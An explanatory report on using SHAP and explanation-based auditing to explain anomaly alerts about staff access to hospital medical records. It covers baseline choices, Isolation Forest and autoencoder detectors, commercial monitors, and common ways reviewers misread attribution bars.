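TreeSHAP can calculate *v*(*S*) without separate background data because the tree stores how many training cases went each way at every cut. If the feature at a cut belongs to *S*, the algorithm follows the branch that the flagged access takes. If not, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighted by those counts. Suppose a cut on days since discharge sent 240 of 256 training accesses to the left and 16 to the right. When the discharge date is not in *S*, the left branch gets 94% of the weight and the right branch 6%.

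Repeating this for every set would still take far too long. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each branch. At the end of a branch, it can credit every feature on the path. The work grows with the number of trees times the number of end points per tree times the square of the tree's depth. For a forest of 100 trees with 256 end points each and a depth of 8, the product is about 1.6 million. With fifty features, the corresponding figure for going through all the sets is over 10²¹.

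Lundberg and colleagues compared the methods on records of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, with 333 features per visit. They estimated that low-noise explanations from methods that work with any model would have taken almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, so it gives the same attributions every time, which helps if a hospital has to reproduce an explanation months later at a disciplinary hearing.

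### What the background data changes

Suppose the privacy office in the example decides to compare night accesses only with other night accesses. It keeps the same detector and flagged session but replaces the background data with night sessions. Assume also that the three features are independent, so the night sessions have the same mix of providers and discharge dates as the full log.

Every background session now has H, so leaving H out makes no difference because the software replaces it with another night-time hour. The average score with no features from the flagged session is the old value for H, 0.20. The average for M is the old value for M and H, 0.60, and for D it is the old value for H and D, 0.25. M adds 0.40 if it comes before D and 0.55 if it comes after, which averages 0.475. D adds 0.05 if it comes before M and 0.20 if it comes after, which averages 0.125.

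| | All sessions as background | Night sessions as background |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| M (other provider) | 0.358 | 0.475 |
| H (night-time) | 0.233 | 0 |
| D (long after discharge) | 0.108 | 0.125 |
| Score of the session | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The hour's attribution has fallen from second-largest to zero, although the detector uses the hour just as it did before and the session still took place at night. M's share of the total has risen from about half to nearly four-fifths.

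Both columns are correct, but they compare the access with different sets of sessions. The column for all sessions shows why this access stands out from everything in the log. A ward manager who knows the nurse works nights would learn more from the other column, which leaves out the hour and shows what was unusual for a night access. A hospital could narrow the background further, to people in the same job or to the employee's own past accesses. In a real log the features would not be independent. If doctors from other hospitals cover many night shifts, for example, the baseline for night sessions would be higher and M's attribution smaller.

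### Marginal, conditional and fixed baselines

Once the background sessions are settled, they can still be used in different ways. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight versions of Shapley values on fraud analysts, classifies the versions by what they substitute for a missing feature. Three versions matter most for access alerts.

| Baseline | What replaces a missing feature | Question it answers for a reviewer |
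|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Values from any background session | Which inputs moved the detector's score away from its average? |
| Conditional | Values from background sessions that match the features already in the set | How does learning each fact about this access change the score to expect? |
| Fixed | Values from one reference session | Why did this access score differently from that one? |

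The invented session used a marginal baseline, which can create accesses that never happen. If the software takes "three in the morning" from the flagged session and "outpatient receptionist" from a background session, it scores a night-time access by a receptionist whose clinic closes at six. An anomaly detector will probably give this combination a high score, which then goes into the average.

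A conditional baseline avoids impossible accesses because it draws only on sessions that match the feature values already in the set. But it can credit a feature that the detector does not use. Suppose a detector uses only the hour, scoring every night access 0.60 and every day access 0.10. A fifth of accesses happen at night, all by staff on the night roster, who never work days, so the average score is 0.20. For a night access, a marginal baseline credits the hour with the full 0.40 difference from the average and the roster with nothing. A conditional baseline credits each with 0.20, because the roster predicts the score as well as the hour does.

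A nurse who suspects that the software penalises night staff would want the marginal version, which correctly shows that the detector does not use the roster. An auditor who wants to know whether night staff get higher scores for any reason learns more from the conditional version. Conditional baselines are hard to calculate with many features, because few or no background sessions will match a long list of feature values.

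With a fixed baseline, SHAP compares the flagged session with one reference session, and any feature that has the same value in both gets an attribution of zero. A reviewer could compare a flagged access with a similar one that an earlier inquiry had cleared, and see only the differences. The attributions depend on the reference session, so the choice needs to be justified. Some software uses the average of every feature as the reference, but with yes/no features this produces a session that is, say, 20% at night, which matches no access in the log.

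Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also list a version that restricts the background to cases with particular model outputs. For access alerts, the background could include only sessions that the detector did not flag. This comparison is close to what a reviewer is likely to ask, which is why the detector flagged this session and not the others.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with a conditional baseline. To make the calculation practical, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, in which case the conditional and marginal versions are the same. Much SHAP software therefore calculates something other than the original definition. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum later argued that the marginal version was the better choice, and the SHAP library's documentation cites their 2020 paper for its "interventional" setting.

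The library's tool for tree models has three settings for this choice:

- "interventional" uses a marginal baseline and needs background data, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random cases;
- "tree_path_dependent" uses the counts of training cases stored in the trees;
- "auto", the default, uses the interventional method if the programmer supplies background data and the path-dependent one if not.

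The path-dependent setting is only a rough substitute for a conditional baseline. In the roster example, it would assign the roster an attribution of zero, because no tree splits on it. The default also depends on whether the programmer passes in background sessions, so two hospitals could run the same detector on the same access and get different attributions. A reviewer can notice the difference if each explanation states its baseline and background data.

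### Isolation Forest: which number, and which sign

Software turns Isolation Forest's count of random cuts into several related numbers, some of which rise as an access becomes more unusual while others fall. The earlier example of a nurse's access at 3 a.m. looks like this in the terms of scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the documentation of a free and popular version of the algorithm:

| Quantity | Value for the nurse's access | More unusual means |
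|---|---|---|
| Average number of cuts (path length) | 5 | Lower |
| Anomaly score as originally defined | 0.71 | Higher |
| `score_samples` | −0.71 | Lower |
| `decision_function` | −0.21 | Lower; below zero counts as an outlier |

The function `score_samples` returns the negative of the original anomaly score. By default, `decision_function` adds 0.5 to this value, so an access that takes exactly the average number of cuts to isolate scores zero.

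According to Visser, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Outliers using Isolation Forest and Shapley Interactions*, SHAP's tool for trees explains the path length. It explains none of the three scores. The path length includes a correction for accesses that the tree never fully separated. With samples of 256, scikit-learn's trees stop after 8 cuts, and if several accesses are still together, the algorithm adds the average number of further cuts needed to separate a group of that size.

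Suppose the average path is 10.2 cuts and the nurse's access took 5. The attributions might be −3.0 for the days since discharge, −1.5 for the hour and −0.7 for the length of the session. Features with negative attributions made the access look more unusual, while a positive attribution would mean that a feature made it look more ordinary. The *Feature Signature* in coniferest, another library for isolation forests, uses the same convention. On a typical SHAP chart for a risk model, positive bars show features that raise the predicted risk, so a developer who puts these attributions on an access alert should reverse the signs or label them clearly.

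Reversing the signs does not turn the attributions into shares of the 0.71, because the formula that converts cuts into a score is a curve and one cut fewer does not always add the same amount. Going from 10.2 cuts to 7.2 raises the score by 0.113, from 0.500 to 0.613. The same three-cut drop from 8.0 to 5.0 raises it by 0.131. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly for such a conversion. A developer who wants attributions that add up to the displayed score can run KernelSHAP on the score itself, but this takes longer and introduces sampling noise. Otherwise the alert can give the attributions in cuts, which few privacy officers will find meaningful, or show only their order.

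Visser and colleagues examined what a single number per feature leaves out. They made two artificial datasets, each with two features that mattered. In the first, normal cases had a high first feature and a low second one, and outliers had the reverse, so either feature alone was enough to identify an outlier. The second also included normal cases in which both features were low or both were high, so only the combination identified an outlier. SHAP gave the two features similar attributions in both datasets, so the attributions did not show whether one feature was enough or both were needed.

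Their remedy is to calculate a separate number for each pair of features. That number was negative in the dataset where the features duplicated each other and positive in the one where only the combination was unusual. They also tried the method on 213 glass samples, including a type that earlier researchers had said was distinguished by its barium and aluminium. SHAP scored 0.84 at picking out those two ingredients and the version with pairs scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

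In the invented session, M and H are such a pair. On their own, M raises the average score by 0.20 and H by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.50. The extra 0.20 comes from the combination, and it grows to 0.30 once D is included. Ordinary SHAP splits this extra amount equally between M and H. A reviewer who sees two separate bars may ask why the user was working for another provider, then why they were working at night, when the useful question is whether they were covering the night shift from another hospital. The free library shapiq calculates these pair effects for tree models, but ten features have 45 pairs, so an alert could show only the largest.

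### Autoencoders: explaining what the network failed to reproduce

Another common kind of anomaly detector, the autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses each record into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the record from them. Developers train it on mostly normal data, so it reconstructs normal records well and unusual ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's actual and reconstructed values.

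The reconstruction errors already show which features the network got wrong, but not why. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a prescription for a large amount of painkillers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the actual amount is 1 and the network's rebuilt value is 0.01. An investigator who sees only this error still doesn't know what made the amount unusual for this patient.

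Their method first picks the features with the largest errors, enough to cover a chosen share of the total error (80% in the charts they showed to users). For each of these, it runs KernelSHAP to find which other features led the network to its rebuilt value. Finally, it separates the features that pushed the rebuilt value away from the actual value, contributing to the anomaly, from those that pushed it toward the actual value, offsetting the anomaly.

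Whether a feature contributes to the anomaly or offsets it depends on the sign of its attribution and the direction of the error. In the example, the network's rebuilt value was too low, so the features with negative attributions contributed to the anomaly. These were the patient's age of 30, his lack of other illnesses and a previous prescription five days earlier. A recent car accident had a positive attribution and offset the anomaly because it made a large amount more plausible. If the rebuilt value had been too high, the signs would mean the opposite.

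For access alerts, this format has an advantage over a plain list of attributions because it includes an innocent explanation if the data contain one. An alert might show that a ward clerk's session was far longer than the network's rebuilt value, that the clerk's role and the time of day contributed to the gap, and that the patient's transfer that afternoon offset it. The reviewer could then check whether the transfer explained the long session.

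Antwarg and colleagues used a million artificial records to test whether the method finds the right features. Two of the six features were sums of others, and the researchers created 5,000 anomalies by replacing one of these sums with a random number. They built the networks by hand, so they knew which features a correct explanation should contain. The method missed one of these features in seven cases and found them all in the rest. A larger set of background records corrected all seven. A background set can therefore change an explanation by being too small, as well as by containing the wrong cases.

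Nobody knows the correct explanation on real data, so the researchers used indirect tests. In one test, they replaced a feature with random noise before training the network and checked how prominently the noise appeared in the explanations. On records of card payments and network attacks, SHAP ranked the noise significantly lower than LIME did.

In another test, the researchers changed the features named in the explanation to ordinary values and measured how far the anomaly score fell. For 400 anomalies in the card data, setting the features chosen by SHAP to their averages lowered the average score from 0.0252 to 0.0173, compared with 0.0181 for features chosen at random and 0.0189 for LIME's. SHAP's lead was statistically significant, but random features did almost as well, so the test is a poor measure of whether an explanation is good. On the network data, setting SHAP's features to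 their averages raised the score from 0.0005 to 0.0006. The score fell, to 0.0003, only when the researchers used the network's rebuilt values instead.

The method was also tested at a large car manufacturer, where an autoencoder checked 15,000 warranty claims with 1,000 features each. Company experts received the 114 most unusual claims with explanations and decided which to inspect further. In interviews afterwards, four of them said the explanations showed clearly where to begin and were more useful for complicated claims than for routine ones. In over 85% of the claims, the top one to three features were enough to explain why the claim was unusual. No group worked without explanations for comparison, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped the experts choose better claims.

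## What existing access monitors tell the reviewer

Some access monitors search the hospital's data for a care-related reason for each access, such as an appointment, and flag the access for review if they find none. Others calculate an anomaly score and use SHAP or a similar method to list the inputs that raised it. An appointment helps the reviewer check whether the access was related to the patient's care, while a list of inputs helps them check how the detector reached its score.

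### Reasons as paths through the hospital's data

Fabbri and LeFevre's *Explanation-Based Auditing* considers patients as well as privacy officers. It describes a possible website where patients could see who had opened their record. Each name would have a short reason beside it, because few patients would recognise the radiologist who read their X-ray.

Their software looks for a path through the hospital's database tables from the patient to the employee who opened the record. Suppose Dr Dave opened Alice's record. The software finds Alice in the appointments table and reads the doctor's name in that row. If the name is Dave, the path is complete, and the software can write that Alice had an appointment with Dave on the date listed.

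A longer path can go through a colleague to link the patient to the person who opened the record. Bob had an appointment with Dr Mike, and the staff table lists Mike and Dave in the same department, so Dave had a possible reason to open Bob's record. An appointment with someone unconnected to Dave would not explain his access.

Fabbri and LeFevre call each general pattern a template, and one template can explain thousands of accesses. The answer to whether a template explains an access is always yes or no, because they considered probabilities hard to interpret. When several templates fit an access, the software lists the one with the shortest path first.

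The software also searches for templates, because an administrator writing them by hand may not know every reason why staff open records. It starts at the patient and extends the path one link at a time, counting how many accesses in the log still fit. It drops any path that fits fewer than 1% of accesses, since extending a path can never make more accesses fit. When a path reaches the employee, it becomes a candidate template for the administrator to approve. In six days of data from the University of Michigan Health System, the software found 277 templates, and 253 of them also turned up in each single day of data the researchers tried.

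Many legitimate accesses had no path because the database lacked a link. The hospital usually booked appointments under the doctor's name only, so nothing connected the patient to the nurse who worked with that doctor. Department codes were little help because doctors and nurses often had different ones, such as "Pediatrics" and "Nursing-Pediatrics".

Fabbri and LeFevre filled this gap by inferring working groups from the log. Two employees are linked if they opened the same record. A record opened by *n* people adds 1/*n*² to the strength of the link between each pair of them. Suppose three employees opened one patient's record, and two of them also opened another that nobody else did. The link between those two has a strength of 1/9 + 1/4, or about 0.36. An algorithm then divides the staff into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

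One of the resulting groups matched the cancer centre and another matched psychiatric care. The psychiatric group included medical students on rotation there that week, so the hospital would have to update the groups regularly.

### The 94% result

The Michigan log covered a week in which 12,000 employees opened the records of 124,000 patients, producing about 4.5 million log entries. When Fabbri and LeFevre included working groups, they could explain over 94% of the accesses on the seventh day.

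Repeat accesses account for much of that figure. If an employee has opened the record before, the software treats the earlier access as the reason for the later one. This makes sense for a nurse who returns to a patient's chart throughout a shift, but it also clears a snooper who opens the same record again.

An employee's first access to a patient's record is harder to explain. Over the whole week, direct links through appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. The researchers then added laboratory, medication and radiology records and tested the templates on the seventh day. The shortest paths explained 34% of first accesses, paths that typically combined two kinds of event 51%, and paths through working groups 73%.

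Longer paths also explain accesses they shouldn't. To measure this, the researchers created one fake access for every real one by pairing employees and patients at random. With appointments, visits and documents, the largest working groups explained about 7 fake accesses for every 93 real ones. When the researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records, the groups explained about one fake access for every two real ones.

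Random employee-patient pairs are easier to reject than real snoopers. An employee picked at random from 12,000 is unlikely to work with the patient's doctor, but a nurse who looks up a colleague's test results may well work with the colleague's doctor. If the colleague had an appointment in the nurse's own department, the software would find a complete path and clear the access. The real log may also have contained improper accesses, and the test counted any that a template explained as successes.

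Even a 94% success rate would leave nearly 39,000 accesses a day to review at Michigan, where the system logged about 640,000 a day. The commercial version therefore also ranks accesses by how suspicious they are. Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), a one-page summary of the technology behind Fabbri's company, Maize Analytics, claims that the technology filters out 95–99% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, the remaining 1–5% would be between 6,400 and 32,000 a day.

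### What an unexplained access shows

An unexplained access means only that the software found no path in the data it searched. The four Michigan departments with the most unexplained accesses were the nurses who help with intravenous lines, anaesthesiology, health information management, and the paging service. Staff in these departments work with patients from all over the hospital, often without an appointment or order in their own name. About a quarter of first accesses concerned patients with no appointment, visit or document in the data. Fabbri and LeFevre attribute this largely to their data leaving out appointments too far from the study week.

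Fabbri and Lefevre (2013), in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, extended the system to use patients' diagnoses. For example, a diagnosis of kidney failure could explain why a dialysis nurse opened a record without an appointment. That would leave the privacy officer with fewer accesses to review, but a diagnosis is weaker evidence than an appointment because it would explain an access by any dialysis nurse in the hospital, including one who has never treated the patient.

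The same search can show how many of a rule's alerts have an innocent explanation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018) examined 8 million accesses from one week, including accesses to the records of relatives and co-workers. Five simple reasons explained 16–43% of the accesses that such rules flagged. The study treats these rates as minimums, since five reasons cannot cover all legitimate work. The rates are far below Michigan's 94%, but that figure covers all accesses, including routine repeats, rather than just flagged ones.

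Some flags also appeared more often than the researchers expected in theory. Snooping could be the cause, but so could geography, because hospital staff and patients often live near the hospital. The study ranked rules by potential risk but could not show which rules find the most misuse, because an access without any of the five simple reasons may still be proper.

Rules that flag access to records work well with a search for the reasons behind that access. UNC Health's *Auditing Access to Electronic Medical Record* describes software that raises flags much like those NHS England suggests, for instance when an employee opens a neighbour's record. Such a flag suggests a motive for snooping, and the search shows whether there is also a work-related reason, such as the patient's appointment with that employee.

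The wording of an unexplained alert matters if the hospital sends it to the employee. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* describes a trial in which a large academic medical centre emailed 219 of the 444 employees its monitor had flagged. The email said they had opened a record "without a known work-related purpose" and that unauthorised access is a privacy violation. The word "known" is important because the employee may have had a purpose that the monitor could not find.

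### SHAP on simulated access logs

Fabbri told Siwicki that monitoring should move beyond counting accesses and "focus on the context of the access". An anomaly detector can also use context if its inputs include it. Hoang's inputs to Isolation Forest included the days since discharge and provider mismatch, which means that the user worked for a different provider from the patient's main one. SHAP then attributed the forest's scores to these inputs.

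Hoang planted anomalies in the simulated logs by following the same five patterns that the competing rule set checked for, which should have given the rules a large advantage over the forest. The reported results are hard to reconcile with this design:

| Dataset | Rules | Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller (about 500 sessions, 99 anomalies), abstract | Recall 1.00, precision about 0.85 | Lower recall than the rules |
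| Smaller, results section | Recall 0.00 | Recall about 0.23, precision about 0.77 |
| Larger (about 1,000 sessions, 200 anomalies) | Recall about 0.48 | Recall about 0.09, precision above 0.9 |

Hoang reports in the abstract that the rules found every anomaly in the smaller dataset, but reports in the results section that they found none, and attributes this to the rarity of provider mismatches. The abstract's figure fits the design better, but the rules then found only about half the anomalies in the larger dataset. Hoang's recommendation that hospitals start with rules "to guarantee coverage" depends on which figure is right.

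On the larger dataset, the forest caught about 18 of the 200 anomalies, with no more than two false alerts. This result doesn't fit the described settings either. Hoang set the forest to flag about 20% of sessions, the true share of anomalies, which should have produced roughly 200 alerts rather than 20. Precision and recall are equal when a detector raises as many alerts as there are anomalies, but here precision was ten times as high as recall.

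SHAP ranked provider mismatch first on the larger dataset, with an average absolute attribution of about 0.6. The hour came next at 0.38, followed by accesses in the past week (0.35), session length (0.34) and days since discharge (0.18). But another chart shows attributions for provider mismatch of around −4 for sessions without a mismatch and above +4 for sessions with one. The average absolute value of those attributions cannot be 0.6, so the two charts must use different scales or one of them is wrong.

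### Influential inputs and useful inputs

Hoang concludes from the high SHAP values for provider mismatch, night access and repeated access that these features are "indeed discriminative", meaning that they help separate improper accesses from proper ones. SHAP values cannot show this because they measure how much an input changed the detector's score, whether or not the score was right.

Suppose someone shuffled the labels in Hoang's dataset, so that a random 200 of the 1,000 sessions counted as improper. The forest would produce the same scores, because it doesn't learn from labels, and SHAP would produce the same attributions, because it uses only the forest and its inputs. Provider mismatch would still rank first, even though it would now be unrelated to which sessions were labeled improper.

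Hoang's other results also count against the conclusion. The forest missed about 91% of the anomalies while relying most on provider mismatch. No input's correlation with the anomaly label exceeded 0.1 in either direction. Hoang takes this as a sign of non-linear relationships, which a correlation can miss, but provider mismatch and the label are both yes/no variables, so the relationship between them can't be non-linear. If half the sessions had a mismatch, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 24% of those sessions were anomalies, compared with 16% of the rest. Provider mismatch could still be useful when combined with another input, such as the hour.

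Hoang could have tested the claim directly because the simulation recorded which sessions were anomalies. For example, Hoang could have removed provider mismatch, retrained the forest and checked whether it found fewer anomalies. Even a drop would mostly confirm the design of the simulation, since Hoang had used unreferred access from another provider to create some of the anomalies.

Two cases show how a reviewer might use the attributions. In the first, a nurse at another provider opened a record at 2:15 a.m., 18 days after discharge and after three accesses the day before. The provider mismatch, the hour and the time since discharge all raised the score. The second case was a false alarm. An on-call physician at the patient's main provider opened a record at 8 p.m., shortly after discharge. The time since discharge and the length of the session raised the score, while the hour and the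 matching provider lowered it.

Hoang argues that such detail helps reviewers separate suspicious accesses from harmless ones. But the most helpful fact in the physician's case, the on-call shift, is not among the attributions Hoang lists. The nurse could also have had a good reason, such as a referral missing from the log.

Hoang did no testing with reviewers and leaves their workload and trust to future research. But the proposed checklist for hospitals includes a SHAP explanation for every alert and says at least 90% of reviewers should complete training in SHAP.

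### Captions, prototypes and commercial products

Hoang reports low recall but cites *Anomaly based threat detection in smart health* as ranking Isolation Forest among the best methods. That study had no labelled anomalies and used clustering measures such as the silhouette score, which shows how cleanly a method separates groups of records. A detector can score well on such measures by separating night accesses from day accesses, without finding any misuse.

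*Enhancing Detection of Anomaly-Based Intrusions in Smart Health Using Explainable AI* (Abbasi, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) adds captions that put LIME and SHAP results into words for non-technical users. The researchers checked how closely the explanations matched the detector, how few features they used, how stable they were and whether LIME and SHAP agreed. They say the approach adds trust, but none of these checks involved a user. Agreement between LIME and SHAP also doesn't show that an alert is correct, because both could give the same reasons for flagging a harmless access.

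A prototype for OpenEMR, an open-source record system, explains anomalies and can also respond to them. Depending on an anomaly's severity, the software can email an alert, restrict the account to read-only access or suspend the account. These steps are reversible, but a false alarm could interrupt a clinician's work before a reviewer has read the explanation.

Commercial monitors already show attributions to reviewers. Imprivata is a major vendor, and its *ONC certification disclosures for the Explanation Based Auditing System* list Maize Analytics as the company's former name on that product. According to an Imprivata customer FAQ (2024), the system first searches for clinical reasons and ranks the most suspicious 1% of accesses, and another model then adds risk scores and explanations.

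A datasheet from Imprivata (2024) shows an example of such an explanation:

| Contributing factor | Weight |
|---|---|
| Admit Date | 59% |
| Event type not usual with this application | 21% |
| Event type not usual with this type of encounter | 21% |

The datasheet does not name the method used to calculate the weights. The weights show which factors influenced the score most, but the label "Admit Date" does not show the date or what was unusual about it. A reviewer might also misread 59% as the probability of misuse, when it is a share of the influence on the score. The same weights could accompany a high or low score.

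The score expresses the system's confidence that an alert will become an investigation, based on what happened to earlier alerts, so it is not a probability of misuse either. Vaquero and Droz (2024), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection Workflows*, a webinar for Imprivata's customers, advise reviewers to open an investigation if they think one may be needed, and say they need not investigate fully before giving the system feedback. The model therefore learns partly from first impressions. If reviewers tend to suspect agency nurses, it could learn to give those nurses' accesses higher scores, which would seem to confirm the suspicion. The system also learns from incidents, and it shows reviewers a random 5% of the low-scoring alerts that it would otherwise close. This may correct some errors, but reviewers still influence the score.

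In the webinar's example, a medical assistant from paediatrics viewed sensitive parts of an adult surgery patient's chart. The alert listed three reasons: the assistant did not usually work this way with similar patients, none of the assistant's colleagues were working on this patient, and the assistant had not acted this way with any other patient that day. The reviewer could then run reports on the assistant's usual activity and on which departments had recently opened the record.

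These sentences are more useful than percentages because the reviewer can check each one against the log. The second is close to Fabbri and LeFevre's search for a working relationship. The webinar also includes a less reliable hint, that the assistant could be a high-risk user because of six other open alerts. Nobody had yet decided whether those alerts were justified, and staff who cover several wards could collect open alerts by doing their job.

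The webinar sets a goal for more than 10% of alerts to lead to an investigation within 90 days of installation. A hospital could meet this goal while dismissing almost 90% of alerts, and some of the investigations would presumably find nothing wrong.

Imprivata's marketing makes broader claims. *Connecting the dots* (2026) says that the company's risk score "is explainable" and shows investigators the behaviour that influenced it. The article gives no figures on whether the explanations are correct or improve decisions. An Imprivata white paper (2026) describes optional AI agents that gather data about an alert and write a summary with recommendations. This could save the reviewer time, but the reviewer would have to check that the summary was accurate and left out nothing important.

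### Two reasons for the same access

Consider again the nurse who opened a record at 3:10 a.m. on 4 May, 40 days after the patient went home. A monitor that searches for care-related reasons might write:

> No appointment, visit, order or note since 25 March links this patient to the nurse or to the nurse's usual working group.

A monitor that uses SHAP might write:

> This access has an anomaly score of 0.71. Compared with all accesses, the time since discharge (40 days) did most to make this access unusual, followed by the hour (3:10 a.m.) and the session length.

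From the first message, the reviewer knows which missing link to look for. The nurse may have moved to a new ward last week, so the working group is out of date. Or a doctor may have phoned to ask about an old blood result, and can confirm the call. The reviewer also needs to know which tables the software searched, because "no order" means little if it had no access to laboratory orders.

The SHAP message lists inputs the reviewer can verify. If the patient returned to hospital on 2 May and the detector used the old discharge date, the main reason for the high score no longer applies. If the nurse always works nights, the hour is not unusual. But if both inputs are correct and the nurse normally works days, the reviewer still doesn't know why the nurse opened the record.

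If the doctor confirms the phone call, the access was proper, but its score and attributions stay the same because it is still just as unusual. If the doctor had instead entered a new order for the patient that night, the search could have found a path through the working group, and the reviewer might not have received an alert.

The search can also clear someone who had no legitimate reason to open the record. If the nurse is a curious neighbour who had already looked at it in April, the software could treat that earlier access as the reason for the new one and remove the new access from the reviewer's list. The anomaly detector would still give that new access a high score.

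## How SHAP attributions are misread

A reviewer can draw a wrong conclusion from correct SHAP attributions. Software usually draws them as bars, and a long bar can easily look like strong evidence against someone. In the invented session, a user from another provider (M) opened a record at night (H), long after the patient's discharge (D). The access scored 0.80, compared with an average of 0.10, and the bars were 0.358 for M, 0.233 for H and 0.108 for D. Suppose the user was a nurse and the hospital sends every access that scores above 0.40 to a reviewer.

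### Taking a large bar as evidence of wrongdoing

When the longest SHAP bar is beside "other provider", working for another provider raised the alert's score more than any other fact did. A reviewer might misread this as the strongest evidence against the person who opened the record, but the score measures only how unusual the access was. The reviewer still needs to find out why that person opened the record.

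A SHAP bar shows how an input contributed to the model's score, not what causes wrongdoing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, but only inside the computer. Changing the provider field in the software changes the score, but that doesn't mean working for another provider makes anyone snoop.

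A SHAP bar can mislead even when the model has learned from confirmed cases. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes "suppressor" variables, which improve a prediction although they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to work out whether a reading is high for that patient. SHAP then gives age a bar, although age on its own doesn't help a doctor identify who has the disease.

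Suppose an access monitor that learns from past investigations estimates improper accesses by subtracting the number of patients on a nurse's ward from the number of records the nurse opened. The average nurse opens 26 records on a ward of 25, which gives an estimate of 1. Another nurse opens 30 on a ward of 22, which gives 8. SHAP attributes 4 of the 7 extra points to the number of records and 3 to the small ward. Nurses on small wards may be no more likely to snoop than anyone else, but the model includes ward size because the number of records a nurse needs to open depends on it.

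The mistake becomes more serious when people act on it. One cardiologist interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* said they would factor a SHAP chart into medication dosing. Haufe and colleagues warn that changing an input can change a model's output without changing the real outcome, just as treating a symptom may not affect the disease. Similarly, a hospital could lower its anomaly scores by moving paperwork from nights to days, without preventing any snooping.

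### Subtracting a bar from the score

The nurse's manager might say, "Take away the 0.358 for the other provider and she still scores 0.44, so there would have been an alert anyway." This conclusion is wrong, even though the subtraction is right. Finding out what the score would have been requires running the detector again with M absent and the other two features unchanged.

The result follows from the averages already given. With H and D taken from the flagged session and the provider taken from the background data, the average score is 0.25. Suppose M is present in 5% of accesses. Then 5% of the scores in that average are 0.80, and the other 95% are the score without M, *s*:

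0.25 = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × *s*, so *s* = 0.22

| Method | Score without M | Alert at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting M's bar | 0.44 | Yes |
| Running the detector again | 0.22 | No |

The manager should have said, "If she had worked for the patient's own provider, the access would have scored 0.22 and nobody would have received an alert." M makes a difference of 0.58 here, more than its bar of 0.358. The bar is lower because it also averages in M's smaller effect when the software has not yet added the hour or the discharge date. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the effect of changing one input is only one of the quantities that a Shapley value averages.

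Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a feature's SHAP bar alone cannot show whether a slight increase in that feature would raise or lower the score. Suppose session length has a bar of 0.2. Someone could build a model with that bar in which slightly longer sessions score higher, and another with the same bar in which they score lower. To do this, they would fix how each model behaves near the flagged session, then adjust how it behaves further away, among the background sessions, until the bar came out at 0.2. A reviewer who sees only the bar can do no better than guess whether a slightly longer session would have scored higher.

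The theorem covers SHAP and every other method with two properties. The attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, and if the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution must reflect only its own effect. The theorem also requires a flexible model and a feature with more than a few possible values. It does not apply to linear models, and it applies better to neural networks such as autoencoders than to Isolation Forest, whose scores change in steps.

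A worst-case proof doesn't show how often the problem arises, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used SHAP to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether a small change in the feature would affect the output at all. SHAP did little better than random guessing on both questions. LIME and two methods based on the model's local slope could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did well on images.

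*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that SHAP values narrow down what a model can be doing if its output changes only at the lines of a known grid and the data cover the whole grid. SHAP values do not narrow this down if the data occupy only a thin slice of the possible combinations of feature values. This is probably the case for access logs, because job, ward, shift and hour depend heavily on one another.

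Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input and running it again. For a yes/no feature such as M, this takes one extra run.

### Treating the bars as separate effects

"The other provider added 0.36, and the hour added another 0.23" sounds like a fair summary of the chart, but it treats the two as independent. Each bar also includes a share of what the features add in combination, such as the extra 0.20 from M and H. The full breakdown looks like this:

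| Source of the increase | M | H | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.350 |
| M and H in combination | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.200 |
| M and D in combination | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| All three in combination | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| Bar | 0.358 | 0.233 | 0.108 | 0.700 |

Half of the total increase comes from combinations of features, and so does more than half of H's bar. A better summary would be, "The provider and the hour both raised the score, partly because outside users rarely open records at night."

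Kumar and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that multiplies its inputs together. If the inputs are independent and average zero, SHAP always divides the output equally among them. Inputs of 10 and 0.5 give an output of 5 and two bars of 2.5. Inputs of 2 and 2.5 give the same bars, so the chart does not show that one input in the first case was 20 times the other.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes "Shapley residuals", which measure what the bars leave out. With a marginal baseline, they capture the effects of such interactions. A reviewer who saw a large residual could tell that the separate bars are a poor summary.

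### Forgetting what the bars compare

If the privacy office uses only night sessions as background data, the bar for the hour (H) falls to zero, although the detector stays the same. The zero means that the hour did not make this access more unusual than other night accesses. The nurse's manager might wrongly conclude that the detector does not use the time of day.

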